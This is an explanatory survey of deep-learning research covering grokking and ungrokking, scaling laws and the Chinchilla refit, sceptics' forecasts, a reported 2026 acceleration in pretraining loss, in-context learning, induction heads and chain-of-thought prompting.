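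### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

This theory implied results that, as far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported. If a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical number, memorising becomes the more efficient option again. The network should then lose its general solution and return to poor test accuracy, an effect they called ungrokking.

Researchers already knew that networks can forget old skills when they train on new data, so some decline would not have been very surprising. But the theory made much more specific predictions. The network would forget even if researchers only removed examples, the decline would be sharp around the critical dataset size, and the final accuracy would not depend on the strength of weight decay. The experiments confirmed all three predictions. Networks that had reached 100% test accuracy on modular addition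 fell to nearly zero when the remaining dataset was small enough, and the curves for different weight decay strengths almost coincided. The team found the same pattern on many other tasks.

They also thought that a network trained on close to the critical number of examples might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and stop at middling test accuracy, which they called semi-grokking. Their theory allowed this but did not require it. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least six clearly semi-grokked, including one that reached 83% test accuracy. The team suspects that many of them would have generalised fully with more training, so semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does.

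Ungrokking is a good example of a surprise that became predictable once someone had explained it. Someone who knew only the 2022 results would have had little reason to expect a sharp threshold, or that the strength of weight decay would make no difference. However, nobody recorded probabilities for these outcomes beforehand, and the predictions appeared in the same paper as the results. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) built on the theory by extending the experiments to networks of different sizes, and found that larger ones have a smaller critical dataset size.

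### Grokking without weight decay

The main weakness of the efficiency theory is that it relies on weight decay, which the million-step division run did not use. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, but more slowly.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) found a clearer counterexample in a two-layer network that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while its parameter norm rose. They attribute the delay to lazy training, in which a network fits the data using the more or less random features it started with, as a linear model would. The network generalises later, when it starts adapting those features to the task.

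If this is right, anything that makes training lazier should lengthen the delay. Multiplying a network's output by a large constant makes training lazier, and Kumar and colleagues could lengthen or remove the delay by changing only this constant, including in the kind of transformer Nanda's team had studied. Large initial parameters also make training lazier, which would explain Liu's results. The team also used the theory to predict how much data grokking needs. For one task with D inputs, fixed features need on the order of D² examples and learned features only about D, so they predicted that grokking could occur between these amounts, and it did.

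It remained unclear why Nanda's networks never grokked without weight decay or something similar. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced such failures to rounding errors. These networks convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, without changing any of its answers. Most of each update then goes into this scaling, which delays generalisation. Eventually the scores are so far apart that the computer rounds away the smaller exponentials when it adds up the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, for instance, adding anything below about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. When this happens on a training example, its loss becomes zero and the network learns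 almost nothing more from it. Small datasets are easier to memorise, so networks trained on them reach this point sooner, sometimes before test accuracy has improved at all.

The failure did come later with more precise arithmetic and earlier with less precise arithmetic. Replacing the softmax with a function that grows more slowly produced grokking without any regularisation. The team also designed a training method that discards the part of each update that only rescales the parameters. One network trained this way reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without a memorising phase. On this account, weight decay helps because it counteracts the rescaling.

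These explanations are partly compatible, and none covers every case. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression, which has no features to learn, so a shift away from lazy training can't be the cause in that case. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the starting point, the strength of the signal, regularisation and the amount of data together determine whether and when grokking occurs. According to the paper, similar learning curves can have different causes.

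### Predicting the length of the delay

Researchers can now calculate, before training, what kind of solution a network is heading towards for one family of tasks. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, returned to the table of ways to reorder five objects. Their 20 ordinary runs all memorised the training data by step 390 but took a median of 64,050 steps to generalise. They used the table's symmetries to calculate a 16-dimensional part of the 120-dimensional space in which the network represents the reorderings. When they confined the representations to that part from the start, the median fell to 150 steps.

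They also started some runs partly inside this region, and chose five candidate formulas in advance for how the starting position would affect the delay. The formula they expected to fit best did. Using data from only the altered runs, it predicted a median of 63,158 steps for the ordinary runs, an error of 1.4%. The other four formulas were off by at least 29%.

This forecast is for the median, and individual runs took from 27,600 to 160,500 steps. It also required other runs on the same task, because the theory doesn't supply the formula's constants. It is still a large improvement on 2022, when the people running the experiments expected nothing to happen. That took four years of further experiments, and the method doesn't apply to tasks without this algebraic structure.

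### Evidence from language models

Language models usually train on each piece of text about once in pretraining, so they have much less chance to memorise it than a network that trains on one small table thousands of times. Varma and colleagues also suggested that language models should progress more smoothly because predicting text draws on many circuits that develop at different speeds, whereas the sharp jump in modular addition depends on having only two kinds of circuit, with none in between.

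Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They found no point at which the model generalised on all the material at once, but they reported "local" grokking, in which the loss on a group of training texts levelled off well before the model improved on related test questions. The delay was longer for harder material. However, they had grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and kept doing so, so the grouping itself partly produced the jump within each group. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, add that Li's team fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so it is unclear how much of the pattern came from pretraining.

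Muckatira and colleagues trained language models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested whether they preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. They compared sentences whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text with sentences whose key phrase did not. For five of the six grammatical patterns that met their criteria, the models reached 80% accuracy first on the sentences with familiar phrases. Random divisions of the same sentences rarely produced such a large lag. But phrases in the training text are also likely to be more common and may be easier, which random divisions don't rule out. The lag also occurred within the first 2,000 steps of training, when a language model is still improving quickly, whereas the 2022 networks generalised long after their training accuracy had levelled off.

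## How far scaling worked and what experts had expected

The language models in Muckatira's experiments had at most 130 million parameters. The largest models of 2024 had thousands of times as many, because companies expected bigger models to be better and paid for them. People who argue about whether the companies were right tend to conflate three claims: that more scale (parameters, data and computing power) keeps lowering the loss, that a lower loss keeps bringing useful abilities, and that scale alone will eventually produce human-level intelligence. A person can accept the first claim and reject the other two, as several well-known sceptics roughly did.

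### Loss and scale

In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error falls as the training data grows. They covered translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and their paper *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* reports the same pattern in all four:

error ≈ a × (number of examples)^(−b)

This is a power law, so every doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the error. The exponent b ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35, so a doubling removed between 5% and 22%. Existing theory mostly implied an exponent of 0.5 or 1, which would have removed 29% or 50%. Real networks improved more slowly than theory suggested, but theory hadn't explained why they improved so regularly. Better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper.

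Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, extended this to larger language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in 2020. When a model has plenty of data and training time, they found that its loss depends on its number of parameters N like this:

L ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. Similar laws held for data and computing power, some across more than seven orders of magnitude. The depth and width of the network mattered little. Kaplan's team expected the trends to end eventually, because text is partly unpredictable and so loss can't fall to zero. They also calculated that their own formulas would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters.

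OpenAI later used such a law to forecast a result in advance. According to its technical report on GPT-4, the company predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It made the prediction shortly after training began, without looking at partial results, and the finished model's loss matched it almost exactly. OpenAI published the forecast only afterwards, and a company has little reason to publicise a forecast that fails. Still, few of the surprising results in deep learning can be compared with a prediction this precise.

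### Chinchilla and the wrong advice on model size

Kaplan's team also advised on how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to be trained on less text. For ten times the computing power, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Several laboratories built models along these lines, including OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

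Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned this advice in 2022. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* they trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the computing power should buy about 3.2 times as much of each. One of their three methods was to fit a formula for the loss:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

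The 1.69 is the loss that would remain at any scale. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. For Gopher, 280 billion to the power 0.34 is about 7,800, which makes the size penalty 0.052. Raising 300 billion to the power 0.28 gives about 1,635, which makes the data penalty 0.251, nearly five times as large. Adding the three terms gives a predicted loss of 1.99.

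The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computation as Gopher. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94. Chinchilla beat the much larger Gopher on most of the tests the team tried, scoring 67.5% against 60% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects.

The formula can also be used to split a computing budget between N and D. Raising N by 1% and cutting D by 1% leaves the amount of computation unchanged, lowers the size penalty by 0.34% and raises the data penalty by 0.28%. These changes cancel at the best split, where 0.34 times the size penalty equals 0.28 times the data penalty. For Gopher the two products are 0.018 and 0.070, so it needed far more text. For Chinchilla they are 0.028 and 0.046, so by DeepMind's formula it was still too large, although by the team's other two methods its size was about right.

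Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found the reason in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* in 2024. They recovered the data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper, refitted the formula, and got noticeably different numbers:

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The original fit described the recovered data poorly. Its stated uncertainty was also so small that, by their estimate, it would have taken over 600,000 training runs to justify, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. With the unrounded constants, the two versions compare as follows:

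| Model and formula | Irreducible loss | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, original | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla, original | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Gopher, refitted | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla, refitted | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

In the refitted formula, Chinchilla's two products are both about 0.028, so its size was close to ideal. The main conclusion still holds, but the error in the original formula had made the case for it look inconsistent.

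Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the Kaplan team's error to its learning-rate schedule, the plan for shrinking the step size during training, which the team had not adjusted to the length of each run. In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found that the schedule mattered little. They reproduced the old law and turned it into the new one by correcting three other things: how the team counted the computation in the network's last layer, how long small models spent warming up, and whether the optimiser's settings suited each model size. These problems distorted the small runs most, which tilted the line that the laboratories extrapolated. The laboratories were right that loss would keep falling, but they lost money by following the wrong scaling law, an error that only new experiments could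 correct.

### From lower loss to useful abilities

To forecast whether a larger model will answer medical questions or write working code, researchers need a second law that connects scale to benchmark scores. These laws are much less dependable than the laws for loss. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that scores followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. On some of the other tasks, scores improved abruptly or fell with scale. Apparently harmless changes, such as using a different text collection to measure the loss, could alter the trend completely.

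Larger models may still improve on the remaining 61%, but somebody extrapolating from small models would often have misjudged by how much. Averages over many tasks are steadier, which is partly why people can correctly predict that the next model will be better while misjudging what it will be better at.

Some of the improvement that people credit to scale came from changes in data and model designs, which scaling laws hold fixed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the model designs published each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text cut the computing power needed to reach the same score about 12-fold, and newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, compared with more than 5 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, so the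 relative gains may differ for the models people actually use.

### What the sceptics said

The best-known doubters held different views, and the record treats them differently.

Some thought progress was about to slow. François Chollet, a Google engineer who had created a popular deep learning library, wrote in December 2017 that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory" in 2016 and 2017. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, argued in a March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, that scaling laws are only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips had weakened. He thought the field might already be close to that point, and that the measures that had improved with scale did not capture genuine comprehension.

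The 2022 essay did badly at predicting what models would soon be able to do. GPT-4 came out a year later and was much more capable than its predecessors. The essay's description of the scaling laws holds up better, since power laws do have diminishing returns. Some people who had built their careers on pretraining later came to think it was reaching its limits. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on.

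Other sceptics made claims that were easier to disprove, because they named particular things a language model could never do. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, published *Climbing towards NLU* in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages from the patterns alone. It can chat convincingly until one of them, attacked by a bear, asks how to build a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it can't help. Bender and Koller argued that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, so a system that sees only words cannot learn it.

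In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the beginning "Three plus five equals" and it failed to complete the sum. They argued that this was beyond any model trained purely on text. That prediction was wrong. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had already appeared by the time they presented theirs in the summer of 2020, and with a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in the test right. Their argument about meaning is harder to test, because they define meaning in a way that no amount of correct output could demonstrate. But even if they are right about meaning, their octopus thought experiment was a very poor guide to what these models would be able to do.

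Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar bet in an interview in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He believed that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it from text. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could answer the question within about a year. In lectures in 2023 he gave a more general argument. Suppose each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

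P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. The algebra is correct, but "irrecoverably" is justified only if a model can't notice a mistake and go back. Later models learned to do that, and they often do better when they write more.

Marcus had made the oldest of these claims in the *New Yorker* in November 2012, weeks after a deep network won that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest. He wrote that deep learning had no obvious way of performing logical inferences and was only part of what an intelligent machine would need. He said that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon. The Riemann proof refutes the idea that neural networks can't reason logically at a high level. It fits better with his view that they should work together with other techniques, since Claude wrote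 the proof in Lean, whose checker is ordinary hand-written logic. However, the checker only confirmed the steps, most of which the network found.

The sceptics were most accurate in doubting that scale alone would produce general intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence if a system can acquire the skill from enough training data. He proposed judging a system by how efficiently it learns something new. To test this, he published ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. By the ARC team's account, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, after an enormous increase in scale. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%.

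OpenAI achieved o3's result on Chollet's puzzles without enlarging the pretrained model. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Chollet said that nobody could have obtained the o3 result by putting more computing power into GPT-4. He had been right that bigger pretraining runs would not solve his puzzles, but he was surprised by how soon another method did. LeCun had also written in 2022 that scaling was not enough. However, he called language models an off-ramp on the road to human-level AI, and the systems that followed still use a pretrained language model as their base.

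Marcus and Chollet were also right that deep learning uses data inefficiently. By common estimates, a child hears at most about 100 million words by age 13, and Chinchilla trained on thousands of times as many. Scaling compensated for this inefficiency but did not remove it.

Samuel Bowman, who studied language models at New York University, warned in his 2022 paper *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers were understating what language models could do by citing the failures of older, weaker systems as though they were limits of current ones. Researchers often cited a 2017 study in which adding one distracting sentence to a passage ruined the answers of sixteen question-answering systems, and they kept citing it as evidence about the whole field after much better models had appeared. Bowman thought this would damage the field's credibility and leave people unprepared for the harm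 that capable systems could do. Bender and Koller made the same mistake with their arithmetic example when they extended GPT-2's real failure to every successor.

### What most researchers believed

A few prominent critics may not represent their field. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives a better idea of the views held in natural language processing (NLP). It reports a survey that Bowman helped to run, which 480 people working on NLP completed in May and June 2022. The results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

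One statement was that scaling up established techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Only 17% of respondents agreed, even weakly, but on average they guessed that 47% of their peers would. Anyone who judged the field by its conversation would have greatly overestimated support for this view.

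A researcher could reject a claim about "any important problem" and still expect scale to achieve a great deal, so the 17% agreement figure may understate what respondents expected. Narrow majorities of the same respondents thought that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The 17% is also a share of people rather than a probability, so it can't be converted into bits of surprise. The survey covered about 5% of the eligible researchers, and 73% of the respondents worked in universities, so it probably included few of the people training the largest models.

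By 2025, opinion had not changed much on the boldest claim about scaling, that it would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people that year for its report on the future of AI research, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Neither majority has been proved wrong, because no company tested scaling on its own. Developers added reinforcement learning, better data and software tools at the same time as they added computing power. Readers may disagree about whether that counts as scaling "established existing techniques", since reinforcement learning is decades old but its large-scale use on language models is recent. Even a correct answer to either survey was of little use for planning. Someone who knew in 2022 that scale alone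 would fall short, and therefore planned for slow progress, would have been unprepared for what the other improvements added.

### The acceleration of 2026

For years, outsiders had to guess how the loss of the leading models was changing. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, all measured on the same held-out collection of OpenAI's own code. The figures are given as log-perplexity, which is another name for the pretraining loss, as Raschka notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). It is the average surprisal per token, calculated here with natural logarithms instead of base 2. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the right token. The model that began to produce major results in mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47%. These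 numbers can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, which was measured on different text.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The estimate is based on 13 models, and their employer, METR, gives a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

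Scaling laws suggest that if computing power grows by the same factor every year, each year's improvement should be smaller than the last. According to the refitted formula, giving Chinchilla ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which takes a hundred times as much computing power, would lower its loss by 0.088. Another hundredfold increase in computing power would lower it by only 0.039. If improvement suddenly speeds up, the developer has either increased its spending on pretraining much faster than before or found a better training recipe.

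Both may have happened at once. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a few months. The published curve fits this well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. If the flat stretch was an anomaly, part of the sevenfold acceleration is a return to the old trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, which METR thinks is partly because Anthropic's loss had never flattened as OpenAI's did.

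The measurement is open to doubt. OpenAI admits that the held-out collection is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the average without any change in ability. But that change came in 2024 and would do little to explain a break in 2026.

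On a generous reading, the people who said that pretraining had hit a wall were right about OpenAI from 2023 to 2025, but capabilities kept improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of capability sped up around when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In 2026 the loss began to fall faster, but METR saw no matching change in two broad indices of capability. One possible explanation from METR's researchers is that models also differ in how well they use a long stretch of output, which affects benchmark scores but hardly affects the loss.

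Kaplan (2026) makes much the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, known for the 2020 scaling laws and now chief science officer at Anthropic, still uses loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much progress loss misses. Among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, those with the same loss still improved over time at 52% of the pace of the best such models (95% interval, 35% to 75%). Loss therefore missed about half of the progress in that group, though Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies.

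Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. At the 2026 rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

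## In-context learning and abilities that appear with scale

Language models became capable of in-context learning without anyone training them for it. In-context learning means doing a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. For example, if a prompt contains "p.l!a/n.e!t = planet" and "w/i.n!d.o/w = window", followed by "g.a/r!d.e/n =", a model that continues with "garden" has picked up from two examples that it should remove the punctuation.

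### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

In 2020, engineers usually got a language model to do a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-3 could do tasks from a prompt alone. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. One task was to restore words that had punctuation or spaces inserted between their letters. The largest model restored about 8% of the words when it had only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. Across 42 benchmarks, scores without examples rose steadily with model size, and scores with examples rose faster, so larger models made better use of the examples.

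Arithmetic improved much less evenly. The model with 13 billion parameters got about half of two-digit sums right and less than 10% of harder problems, while the largest model got 80% of three-digit additions right. The largest model probably wasn't repeating memorised answers, because the team found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions from the test in the training text, and the model's mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1. But it got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right, and no model could spell words backwards.

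GPT-2 had already shown a weak form of in-context learning in 2019. It correctly answered 4% of the questions in one benchmark and scored 55 points on another, more than 35 points behind the best systems of 2020. Earlier networks that learned well from a few examples had needed special training, in which engineers reshuffled the labels in every sequence so that the network had to use the examples. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) called GPT-3's ability surprising because the model had been trained only to predict text.

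Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, were probably less surprised. They reasoned that loss falls smoothly with scale and tracks performance on many tasks, so in-context learning might improve with scale too. They published this argument with the results, so it isn't a forecast recorded in advance. But they had trained a model ten times larger than any comparable one partly to test it.

Xie and colleagues explain the ability by the coherence of ordinary documents. To predict the next word of a biography, it helps to infer that the text is a biography and whom it is about. The same inference can identify the task that the examples in a prompt have in common:

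P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The sum is over possible tasks, and each further example puts more of the probability on the right one. On the team's artificial data, larger models learned better from their prompts than smaller models with the same pretraining loss.

### Induction heads

A transformer has many attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) studies a pair of heads that together continue repeated patterns. For example, a text might mention "the Dursleys" twice, with the name split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". The first head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "urs" records that "D" came before it. At the second "D", the other head, called the induction head, attends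 to "urs" because "D" came before it, and raises the probability that "urs" comes next. The same steps then produce "leys".

The method works for any tokens, even in random sequences the model has never seen. It also causes some mistakes. Once induction heads formed, models became worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter" in a passage where "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. This gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short stretch of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. The gap then stayed the same for the rest of training and was about the same in models of very different sizes. The team found this surprising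 because most abilities improve gradually and are better in larger models.

Induction heads formed during the same stretch of training. Single-layer models cannot combine two heads in this way, and they showed no jump. When the team changed the design so that one layer was enough to form induction heads, these models showed the jump too. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For large models, the team had only correlations, some based on just 15 points in training.

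Later work suggests that the induction-head explanation doesn't extend to few-shot learning, the ability that made GPT-3 famous. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed heads from 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters and measured both the loss gap and accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. Accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task. Adding that output to a model's calculations can make the model do the task without good examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads that weren't also function-vector heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. The loss gap depended more on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in three other models.

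Even the copying of repeated sequences doesn't depend only on a few heads. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing each model's five main induction heads reduced its gain from repetition by between 3.6% and 63.7%. But Olsson's team may have found an important step, since Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and change later in training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical study of a simplified transformer, found that the time induction heads take to form grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that time.

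### Why the training data matters

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) examined whether the training data causes in-context learning. Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels or find a matching character in the sequence and copy its label. They then tested the networks on new characters with randomly assigned labels, so only copying worked.

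Networks learned from the sequence when the same character appeared several times in it and when there were many rare characters. Giving a character several possible labels also helped. The team was surprised that making each character's images more varied helped too. The variation made matching harder, but it had an even greater effect on memorising.

Ordinary text has similar properties. A rare name may appear ten times on one page and then not again for a thousand pages, and many words change meaning with context. Word frequencies also roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common word appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Networks trained on characters with this distribution memorised the common ones and still learned new ones from the sequence.

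Chan and colleagues found no in-context learning in recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time. But Xie and colleagues found it in recurrent networks trained on artificial text, so in-context learning does not always require a transformer.

### In-context learning that fades

Chan's team trained for 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the most favourable setting for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded as the networks came to rely on memorised labels, while the training loss kept falling. This is roughly the reverse of grokking, and researchers had missed both effects because they stopped training too soon. A penalty on large parameters seemed to prevent the fading.

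Two years later, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, identified what replaces in-context learning in a two-layer network. By the end of training, the network had memorized characters' labels but gave a label only if it also appeared in the prompt. This strategy developed slowly and used the same second-layer heads as in-context learning, so it helped in-context learning to appear, though it later replaced it. In-context learning lasted when the researchers made the matching image in the prompt identical to the one in the question.

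Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, point out that it is puzzling that networks generalise to new tasks at all. If a network's training tasks all consist of multiplying by 1 or by 3, and it is then given several examples of multiplying by 2.2, the strategy that minimises training loss is to assume the task is one of the two familiar ones and multiply by 3. Turnbull and Simon analysed a simpler kind of learner on tasks like this and found that the method that generalises to new tasks is a rough version of the one that memorises the training tasks. The learner reaches the general method first and, with enough data, goes on to memorise. They also substantially delayed memorisation in transformers by removing finer statistical patterns from the training tasks while keeping the number of tasks the same.

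More varied data may prevent in-context learning from fading at all. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small networks on sequences from K different random processes. With a low K the networks memorised the processes, and with a moderate K they generalised for a while before memorising. The generalising period lasted longer as K rose, and the trend suggests that it never ends above a certain K. Ordinary text probably contains far more kinds of task than these artificial datasets, so the fading in small networks is weak evidence that large language models will lose in-context learning.

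### Asking for intermediate steps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2022) showed that existing models could reason much better than their benchmark scores suggested if the examples in the prompt included worked solutions. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

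The team used eight worked examples and tested models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did slightly worse than they did without them. Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only once models reach around 100 billion parameters, but in their own figures the middle-sized PaLM tripled its score. On problems that need a single calculation, writing out steps made little difference to the largest models' results.

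The team also tested why the steps worked, using another large model, Google's LaMDA. Its accuracy rose from 6.5% to 14.3% when it wrote out steps. When it wrote a row of dots instead, which gave it more computation but no reasoning, it scored 6.4%. When it wrote the reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%. The improvement therefore came from writing useful steps before answering.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) showed that models could be prompted to reason step by step even without worked examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised GPT-3's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier set of arithmetic problems, according to Aran Komatsuzaki's summary of the paper.

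Nobody had to retrain the models to get these gains. PaLM's score of 17.9% seriously understated its reasoning ability, so a forecast based on that score would have started too low. Developers later trained models to reason at length, which raised their scores much further.

### Abrupt jumps and scoring rules

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper argues that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. GPT-3's arithmetic seems to fit this description.

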